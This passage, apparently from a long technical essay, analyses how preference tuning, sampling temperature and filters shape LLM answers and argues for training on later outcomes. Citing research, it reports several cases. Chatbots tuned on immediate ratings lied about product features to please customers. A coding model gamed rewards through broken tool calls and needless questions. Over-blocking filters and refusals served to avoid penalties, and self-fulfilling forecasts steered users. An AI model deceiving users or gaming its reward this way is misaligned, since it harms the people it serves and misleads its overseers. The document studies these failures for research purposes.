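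The next model, Fable 5.1, launched in September and was more capable in cybersecurity, so Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This choice is consistent with the threshold formula, because a more capable model can do more damage with a bad answer, which raises *H* and lowers the threshold. Unless classifiers improve at the same rate as models, innocent users of the most capable models will face the most refusals.

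Anthropic's other solution is to check who is asking. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the version without Fable's extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

This partly reverses OpenAI's argument for judging the output. An answer that is right for a hospital laboratory can be wrong for an anonymous user, and no check of the text can distinguish the two cases. A provider can verify an organisation in advance, even though intent may be hard to read from a prompt. Verification does little for a student or independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

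On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had delayed its next model by six weeks and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

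Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. On that view, a model and its filters are one product, and the company shouldn't release the model until the filters are ready. The pause is also fairly strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't consider its current filters good enough for its next models, since it gives up sales by waiting.

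### Four permitted answers

These methods don't help choose between answers to the question about the brother who hasn't repaid £500. OpenAI's method applies to prompts in a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing, hate or privacy, and a quarrel over a family loan doesn't fall into any of them. If the reward models scored the four answers anyway, each would get a safety score of 1, so its reward would equal its helpfulness score. The choice would again depend on what kind of answer the helpfulness model had been trained to score highly.

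A filter would also let all four answers through. "It depends" contains nothing dangerous, and neither does a refusal to advise. Answer A, "Yes, he is using you", states the brother's motives, which the model has no way of knowing. But it doesn't help anyone write malware or culture a virus, so under the content rules it is as acceptable as B, the advice to ask him what happened.

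## What the stages choose when they are combined

The filter blocks none of the four answers about the brother, so the other stages determine which one is chosen. Each stage works on the previous stage's distribution, and under simple assumptions one formula gives the result.

### One formula for the pipeline

At its optimum, preference tuning multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ then raises the result to the power $1/\tau$. Truncation keeps a set *V* of likely answers, and a filter removes a set *F* of forbidden ones. Rescaling by *N* makes the remaining probabilities sum to one:

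$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N(x)} \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]^{1/\tau} \mathbf{1}[y \in V]\; \mathbf{1}[y \notin F]$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}\; e^{r(x,y)/(\beta\tau)}$$

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ divides the reward by $\beta\tau$ instead of $\beta$, so halving the temperature has the same effect on the reward term as halving $\beta$. A low temperature therefore acts like stronger preference tuning, except that it also sharpens the reference model's distribution.

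*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same expression from the training objective. The KL penalty combines a penalty on text that is improbable under the reference model with a bonus for entropy, and both normally have the weight $\beta$. Changing the weight of the entropy bonus to $\beta\tau$ produces exactly the distribution above, before truncation and filtering. A temperature of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as halving the weight of the entropy bonus.

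The last factor in the formula assumes that the system draws another answer after the filter blocks one. Many products instead show a refusal or switch to a fallback model. The blocked probability then goes to the refusal or the fallback model's output, and the other answers don't become more likely.

### The brother's case from start to finish

With $\beta = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and the rewards from the section on preferences, the results for the four answers are as follows. A min-p cutoff of 0.05 applied after the temperature step would remove only C.

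| | Reference model | After tuning | Temperature 0.5 on whole answers | Temperature 0.5 on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "he is using you" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| B, ask him what happened | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| C, refusal | 0.10 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| D, "it depends" | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On whole answers, the probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.53. Tuning with $\beta = 0.5$ and no temperature change would have raised it to 0.63. The result is lower here because the temperature change squares the reference model's probabilities, so they favor B over A by 9 to 4 instead of 3 to 2.

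B is the most likely answer in the last column, which is closer to what real software does. B and D both begin with "It", so that token has a probability of 0.54, against 0.45 for A's first token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the general difference between the two methods as a sum of powers versus a power of sums. Whole-answer sharpening squares each answer's probability before adding, so "It" gets a weight of $0.413^2 + 0.123^2 = 0.19$, less than A's $0.453^2 = 0.21$. Token-level temperature adds before squaring, so "It" gets $0.54^2 = 0.29$. In the limit of zero temperature, every user gets A under whole-answer sharpening and B under token-level temperature.

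The comparison with stronger tuning therefore holds when the setting is applied to whole answers, but it can fail for real samplers, which apply it to each token. In this example, applying it to each token makes the answer that raters like most appear less often.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that sharpening each token and sharpening the whole answer differ by a correction for how the text may continue, except on the last token, where they agree. Computing the correction exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation. Karan and Du instead approximate whole-answer sharpening by repeatedly regenerating part of a draft and accepting or rejecting the change according to its probability. On three small models, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on competition maths and beat it on some other tasks, without using a reward. Some of the gain from a reward stage may therefore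 be sharpening that a sampler could also provide.

### Variety that sampling can't bring back

The formula suggests that raising the temperature won't restore the distribution the model had before tuning, because $1/\tau$ applies to the reward and the reference model alike. At a temperature of 2, the tuned toy model gives A 0.38, B 0.36, D 0.20 and C 0.06. Higher temperatures push all four probabilities towards 0.25, and none of them returns the original 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40.

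Measurements on real models mostly agree. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested models that had been through DPO and further training on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, and the measure of spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The experiment stopped at 1, and higher temperatures can make the text incoherent. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for short stories about a doctor, it often named the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but some turned into fragments of code and non-words.

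To fix this, they change the entropy weight during training, which amounts to applying a temperature above 1 to whole answers. This kept the text readable at much higher settings. But the developer has to choose the amount of variety before training and can't adjust it for each request.

Preference tuning isn't always the main cause of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

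| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating examples from just two teacher models, before training used any comparisons between answers. The formula's $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was therefore already narrow. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety from a broader mix of examples, so DPO had more variety to remove. Switching off the Think model's reasoning did not restore variety.

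Some of this loss is welcome, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and around 60% remained on maths. A model judge preferred stories from the tuned versions to those from the pretrained one more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The wording of the stories became more varied as their content converged, so a user who presses "regenerate" may get the same advice in different words.

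*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that some models start out more varied than the human text they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

Narrowing also weakens the later stages that depend on several drafts. Majority voting over 16 drafts raised the pretrained Olmo model's accuracy on school maths by 24 points, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 because it was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because most drafts repeated the same mistake.

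### What a probability means after tuning

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard reference for the finding that pretraining produces good calibration and later training damages it.

The composition formula gives one reason to expect this. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, that the reference model finds them equally likely, and that majorities of this size are right 70% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, at the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, the tuned model gives the preferred answer 99.98% of the time, even though the only evidence for that answer is a majority that is right 70% of the time. The reward itself may be a second cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that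 reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated the effects of the training methods by comparing models from the same lineage. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated. However, pretrained models also lost their calibration on maths when they reasoned before answering, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of miscalibration.

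*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model further on the same tasks in different ways. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 13.5 after reinforcement learning. The model had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so supervised fine-tuning seems able to repair the damage to calibration, at least on tasks that the fine-tuning data covers.

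How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the probabilities. A rule such as "answer only when at least 90% confident" needs good calibration, but an overconfident model can still rank drafts in the right order.

But tuning also changes the order. By summed log-probability, the untuned toy model ranks D first, while the tuned one ranks A first at −0.79, then B at −0.89 and D at −2.10. The tuned model's score includes the raters' preference, so ranking drafts by it counts that preference again, though a developer may think of the ranking as a second opinion from the model.

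Best-of-*n* has a similar effect when it uses the reward model that guided the tuning. With four drafts, 59% of users receive A if the drafts come from the reference model, 91% if they come from the tuned model, and 95% if the system also applies a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers.

### Temperature and the number of drafts

A system that scores several drafts usually needs a higher temperature than one that returns its first draft. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) cites Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, as an example. Its best temperature was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, where a single correct attempt counted as success.

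The usual explanation is that more drafts reward variety. For any single problem this is wrong, as Slocum and colleagues also point out. If each draft succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* drafts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

This rises with *p* for every *k*, so for any single problem, the temperature that is best for one draft is also best for a hundred. The best temperature changes with the number of drafts only because developers choose one temperature for many problems. Jeong gives an example in which half the problems are easy and half are hard. At temperature $\tau$, the success rate per draft is $0.60 - 0.30\tau$ on the easy problems and $0.25 + 0.15\tau$ on the hard ones.

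| Drafts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With ten drafts, the system solves nearly every easy problem at either extreme of temperature, so it can trade some reliability on easy problems for better results on hard ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 cuts the overall failure rate from 2.8% to 1.0%. The best temperature commonly rises as drafts are added, but with other success rates it can fall.

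*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) compared mixtures of temperatures with single temperatures on four open models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of at least 16 temperatures. The best mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of drafts, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned a single temperature to the number of drafts. They think this is because temperature matters mainly for questions that take roughly as many drafts to solve as the system makes. The system solves much easier questions and fails much harder ones regardless of temperature, so the developer needs to know the number of drafts more than the difficulty of the questions.

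Similarly, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) found in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* that the best temperature for majority voting rose with the number of votes and changed little beyond 32. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. This difference fits the composition formula, since a distribution that training has already sharpened can be sampled at a higher temperature before it produces nonsense.

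The results for best-of-many assume a checker that recognises every correct answer. With an ordinary reward model, a higher temperature can make the results worse. In the earlier example, the untuned model produced answer E, the flattering answer that the reward model overrated, in 0.1% of drafts. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers raises that to 1.6% of drafts. With best-of-16, about 23% of users then receive E, compared with 1.6% of users without the temperature change. For advice, where nobody has a reliable checker, drawing more drafts is a poor reason to raise the temperature.

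### What no stage scores

Apart from the settings $\beta$ and $\tau$, the composition formula uses only the model's probabilities, the reward and the rules for what to cut. It could also have included $u(x,y)$, which measures how users who asked *x* and received *y* are doing some months later, and $w(x,y)$, which measures how the same answer turned out for people outside the conversation, such as the brother. Both are averages over many cases, so in principle someone could estimate them even though nobody knows how a particular loan will end.

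The standard pipeline uses neither. If a survey found that people who received A mostly lost both the £500 and the brother, every number in the table above would stay the same until somebody changed the reward.

Predictions of $u$ and $w$ do affect the choice. A thoughtful rater may score A lower because it seems likely to start a feud, OpenAI's helpfulness score can reward attention to the user's well-being, and content policies cover some kinds of foreseeable harm to others. But these predictions are based on the text, and no stage checks them against what happened. In the notation of Welleck and colleagues, the learned scoring function is a proxy for a proxy of what the user finds acceptable. The user's later situation would be one step further removed, and the brother's further still.

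This omission differs from a malfunction, in which a stage misses its own target, as when a reward model overrates E or a filter blocks a nurse's harmless question. Engineers can find malfunctions by checking the stage against what it is supposed to measure, and better data usually reduces them. More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the omission, because they would only establish more precisely that 62% of raters prefer A to B.

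An engineer would find no malfunction in the brother's case, because the reward model fits the comparisons, tuning has reached its optimum and the filter is correct to block nothing. With whole-answer sampling, the model would still tell 53% of the people who ask that their brother is using them.

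## The case for training on what happens after the answer

Suppose someone followed up months later with the users who had asked about their brothers and scored how things had turned out. Users who received A ("he is using you") average −1, because most lost both the £500 and their relationship with their brother. Those who received B and asked their brother what had happened average +1. Users who received C or D average 0, because their situation didn't change. These invented scores are values of $u(x,y)$, the later value to the user, which the standard pipeline leaves out.

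| | Raters' score | Later value | Reference model | Tuned on ratings, β = 1 | Tuned on ratings, β = 0.5 | Tuned on later value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "he is using you" | 2.0 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| B, ask him what happened | 1.5 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| C, refusal | −1.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 0.07 |
| D, "it depends" | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
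| **Mean rating** | | | 0.75 | 1.51 | 1.78 | 0.91 |
| **Mean later value** | | | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

As intended, preference tuning here doubles the mean rating at β = 1 and raises it further at β = 0.5. But the mean value to the user falls from 0.10 to −0.04 and then to −0.28, so users would have been better off with the untuned model.

A developer could fix this and still use the ratings. Adding half of the later value to each rating gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 2.0. At β = 1, the mean rating is then 1.43, slightly below the 1.51 from ratings alone, and the mean later value is 0.37.

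### A rating is already a forecast

People mostly ask for advice because they have to decide something. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the usefulness of such an answer depends on what the user does after reading it and how that works out, and so isn't a property of the text itself. A thoughtful rater already guesses at this when choosing between answers, so training on outcomes keeps the goal of preference tuning and replaces the guess with an observation.

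This argument seems right for purchases, medical questions and family quarrels. It is less convincing for a poem or a joke, which can be worth having even if it has no later effect.

The guess is also weak because much of the rater's information comes from the answer itself. A user who has just read that his brother is using him will probably think that cutting his brother off is a good decision, and so that the advice was good. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, describes the same pressure on ordinary preference labels. Raters compare responses within a single session, which favours agreement and validation of the user's framing even when this leads to worse longer-term outcomes. Companies rarely measure those outcomes, which are hard to turn into a training signal.

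### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues express the problem as a difference between two quantities. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as whether the brother has lost his job. Let $z_y$ be the user's state of mind after reading answer *y*, and let $U(s, z_y)$ be how well the user can expect to do by acting on that state of mind if the world is in state *s*. In slightly simplified notation,

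$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y) = \sum_s b(s \mid z_y)\, U(s, z_y), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \sum_s P(s)\, U(s, z_y)$$

Here *b* is what the user believes about the world after reading the answer. *P* comes from a world model, a program that predicts what is true and what will happen. *P* must not depend on the answer. When the world model is a language model, the developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

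The answer affects foresight value through what the user does and what the user believes, so a chatbot can raise foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. The user's beliefs affect hindsight value only through the decisions they lead to.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has only a 4K set. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot is honest, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the set is 8K and leaves the customer 95% convinced, the customer buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. The world model has the set's real specification, so the hindsight value is −1 and hindsight feedback penalises the lie.

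The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose it reported the opposite outcome for a quarter of the users who received A or B. A's average would shrink from −1 to −0.5 and B's from +1 to +0.5. Tuning on these scores at β = 1 would still favor B, giving it a probability of 0.44 and A 0.11. A world model that systematically predicted good outcomes for confident advice, even when the advice was wrong, would be a much bigger problem.

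Evaluators also need to see consequences over a long enough period. Liang and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor γ per step and show that, if an evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can account for at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the possible difference between two answers. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, this limit is 53% after five months and 7% after two years. The time needed depends on the subject, since a customer finds out a television's resolution on the first evening, while a family quarrel may take years to unfold.

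### Training a shop assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three advice settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each, the chatbot is given a table listing the prices and eight features of three options. The customer has one absolute requirement but can't see the features, so they have to ask. Some entries are unspecified, so the chatbot can bluff.

The assistants were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes and gave the feedback. It compared conversations from two shops and chose one service over the other. With immediate feedback, it chose before receiving the outcome of the purchase, while with "partial hindsight" it first received limited information, such as whether the item met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and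 a separate test set of 1,200.

The researchers then measured the customer's utility on a scale from −1 to 1:

- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one test, two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. A third set cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that this set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

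The main results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task are below, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

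Satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate feedback, until nearly all the simulated customers were delighted with the service, but their average utility fell to −0.71. No purchase can score lower than −1, so at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the one feature they needed.

A chatbot that told everyone to buy nothing would have scored 0. That is better than either model trained on immediate feedback, and not very far below the models trained with hindsight. Training with hindsight removed most of the damage, but the resulting models weren't especially good shop assistants.

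PPO did significantly more harm than DPO under immediate feedback. This fits the earlier evidence on over-optimisation, since a method that optimises a faulty score more effectively should exploit the score's faults more. The last row supports the claim that the world model need not be perfect, since Llama-2-7B simulates outcomes less accurately than the model ten times its size but still produced positive utility.

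The pattern was the same for Llama-3-8B in the restaurant and course settings. Training on shopping alone also changed how the model behaved elsewhere. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, its average accuracy on questions about made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. Its rate of refusing to reveal private email addresses rose from 0.62 to 0.71 with hindsight and fell to 0.58 with immediate feedback. A measure of how far its answers shift to suit the user's opinions barely changed. These effects are modest, but they suggest the model learned something more general than how to describe products.

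### The same experiment with people

Simulated customers might be unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. The participants shopped in ten scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both tuned with DPO. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

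| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on thumbs-up buttons. A company that compared these two chatbots by asking customers right after the conversation would have found almost no difference and might have released the worse one. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility. For the other model, the correlation was significant, presumably because customers were judging accurate information.

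The participants were real people, but they had no real stake in the choice because the researchers assigned their requirements and nobody paid for a television. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the task took about five minutes.

### Where simulated hindsight runs out

Training still relied entirely on a simulated customer. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement on shops were only 74%, all ten would still match about one time in twenty.

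Improving user simulators may involve a trade-off between realism and the quality of their feedback. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of Google's open models, to imitate users together with their unspoken reactions. When these reactions consisted only of ratings, the simulator gave the best feedback but was the least realistic. Adding thoughts and explicit comments made it more realistic but its feedback somewhat worse. Hindsight simulation needs both realism and good feedback, because the simulated person has to act on the advice and then judge the result.

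One of Liang and colleagues' failure cases shows a more basic limit. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher did have adjustable racks and the customer never found out about the cheaper one, so hindsight about the purchase would have revealed nothing wrong.

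Real life usually provides only partial hindsight. A user who cuts off his brother sees what happens next, but not what would have happened if he had asked about the money first. He may be content with losing his brother, even though his brother was about to repay him. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the outcome information, and it did align ratings with utility. Only a simulation could provide that information for a family quarrel, and its prediction of what would have happened otherwise would be hard to check.

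Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. That is easy when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, but whether the user is better off without a brother who borrows from the whole family depends partly on what he values, and his view may change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people and suggest personalised simulations, which they haven't built. So the experiments show convincingly that immediate ratings can train a model to mislead people, and that hindsight helps when success is easy to define. They give much weaker evidence that anyone could compute the −1 and +1 in the brother example.

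### Using what real users do next

Deployed systems offer an alternative to simulation, since users often reveal whether an answer worked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses their follow-up messages. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets something longer and complains. The method then recalculates how likely the model finds each token of its original answer when the complaint is included in the context. Tokens that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training lowers their probability, and it raises the probability of tokens that become more likely.

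Training on users' follow-up messages requires no raters and no separate reward model. But most follow-ups probably arrive within minutes, and they show whether the answer followed instructions more often than whether the advice was sound. A user who returns after six months to report, for example, that his brother had lost his job provides more information about the advice, but such users are much rarer.

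Developers of programming tools get evidence sooner. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals for its coding model, Composer, and can release a retrained version about every five hours. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, this training increased the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. A programmer's decision to keep an edit is a downstream effect, though a fairly immediate one.

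The model also learned to avoid bad outcomes without doing better work. It made broken tool calls, which escaped negative rewards, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An adviser trained on later value could learn something similar. In the brother example, C and D both score 0, so refusing or saying "it depends" is the higher-scoring choice whenever a model predicts that its advice will turn out worse than nothing. That is sometimes the right decision, but it can also be just a way to avoid a penalty.

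### What OpenAI says it optimises

Companies have started to say that their goal is lasting benefit. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It mentions the update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and promises better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". This is very close to Liang and colleagues' diagnosis.

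The post discusses a question similar to the one about the brother. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT is supposed to ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons instead of giving a verdict. This approach would favour B over A.

The measures the post describes are less ambitious than the goal. The only concrete metric it mentions is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI interprets as evidence of usefulness. That could be right, but a user might also return every day because the quarrel with his brother keeps getting worse. OpenAI also worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for evaluating long conversations. These probably improve answers, but scoring a conversation against a rubric is still a judgment of the text. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI measures whether users did what they came for, or whether that measurement affects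 training.

OpenAI has directly studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects users. It says it aims to build AI that "maximizes user benefit while minimizing potential harms", and it cautions against generalising from the results because people respond so differently. That caution is sensible, and it also shows that such research is far from providing a reward for each answer.

### Blocking answers by their predicted harm

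A system can also take consequences into account without being trained on them, by predicting what an answer would lead to and withholding the answer if the predicted outcome is bad enough.

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found that safety-tuned models tend to react to alarming words instead of thinking through what would happen, a fault it calls consequence-blindness. Training on examples of reasoning about consequences made models harder to trick while keeping them useful. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) formalises this focus on consequences by adding a state after the last token to represent the physical or social result of the answer. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) have the model list possible harms and analyse their consequences before it answers. They report up to 32% less harmful behaviour than without these instructions. All these methods still rely on the model's own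 forecast, and none compares it with what actually happens.

The most developed proposal takes uncertainty about the forecast seriously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories τ about the world, each with a plausibility based on the data *D*. Averaging their estimates of harm could drown out a member who is right. The guardrail instead finds the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm,

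$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

and blocks the action *x* if this theory's probability of harm exceeds a threshold *C*.

Suppose a guardrail considers answer A and defines harm as the user bitterly regretting the break with his brother.

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother is exploiting him | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
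| The brother has lost his job | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| The brother is seriously ill | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average probability of harm is 0.18, so a threshold of 0.20 would let the answer through. The cautious rule uses the second theory's 0.40 and blocks the answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this rule uses, provided the true theory was among the candidates.

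Real data aren't independent, so they also give a version that keeps every sufficiently plausible theory and uses the one that predicts the greatest risk. For its guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the plausibility cutoff has to be very low, below 0.05 times the weight that the true theory had at the start.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps and "exploded" if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required a cutoff below 0.00005. With the cutoff near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. With moderate cutoffs, it performed about as well as simple averaging. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities failed often at a threshold of 0.1, because taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each carries a 93% risk of explosion.

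*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed to use such a predictor, called Scientist AI, to check the actions and answers of other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then refined the rule to compare releasing an answer with withholding it. The system withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}} \ge \alpha$$

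where each *p* is the predicted probability of harm. An answer that raises the probability from 1% to 3% scores 1.12, while one that raises it from 50% to 52% scores only 0.08. The rule is therefore most sensitive to answers that multiply a rare risk. It also assumes that silence is the safe option, which isn't true for someone asking about chest pain.

These guardrails remain largely theoretical. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, describes the new paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail and that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

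Even a perfect guardrail would help the man with the £500 loan less than training on outcomes could. It might stop A, but it would make B more likely only if the system drew another answer. Bengio and colleagues deliberately accept this limit. Their guardrail may use predicted consequences to withhold an answer, but they forbid any training signal that depends on them, because a model rewarded for what happens after its answers could learn to steer the people who read them.

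## The case for keeping later effects out of the training signal

If a model's reward depends on how people fare after reading its answers, good advice can raise the reward, but so can answers that change what people do, want or report in ways that happen to score well. The developer can't easily tell from the score which of these the training has reinforced. Bengio and colleagues ban rewarding consequences because of this risk, which applies even to a system that only makes forecasts.

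### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a user asks how likely it is that his brother will never repay a £500 loan. If the model says 99%, the user cuts his brother off, and the brother, with little reason left to pay, keeps the money in 99% of such cases. If the model says 10%, the user asks his brother what happened, they agree on instalments, and the brother defaults in only 10% of cases. Either forecast is accurate once the user has heard it and acted on it.

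Log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected values here are

$$-0.99\log 0.99 - 0.01\log 0.01 = 0.056, \qquad -0.10\log 0.10 - 0.90\log 0.90 = 0.325$$

Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the 99% forecast, because it makes the future easier to predict. That forecast leads the user to lose both the money and his brother, but the training loss contains no term for whether the future it brings about is good.

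The best-scoring forecast need not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula for the readers' response, exactly three forecasts come true. Applying log loss to it gives these results:

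| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

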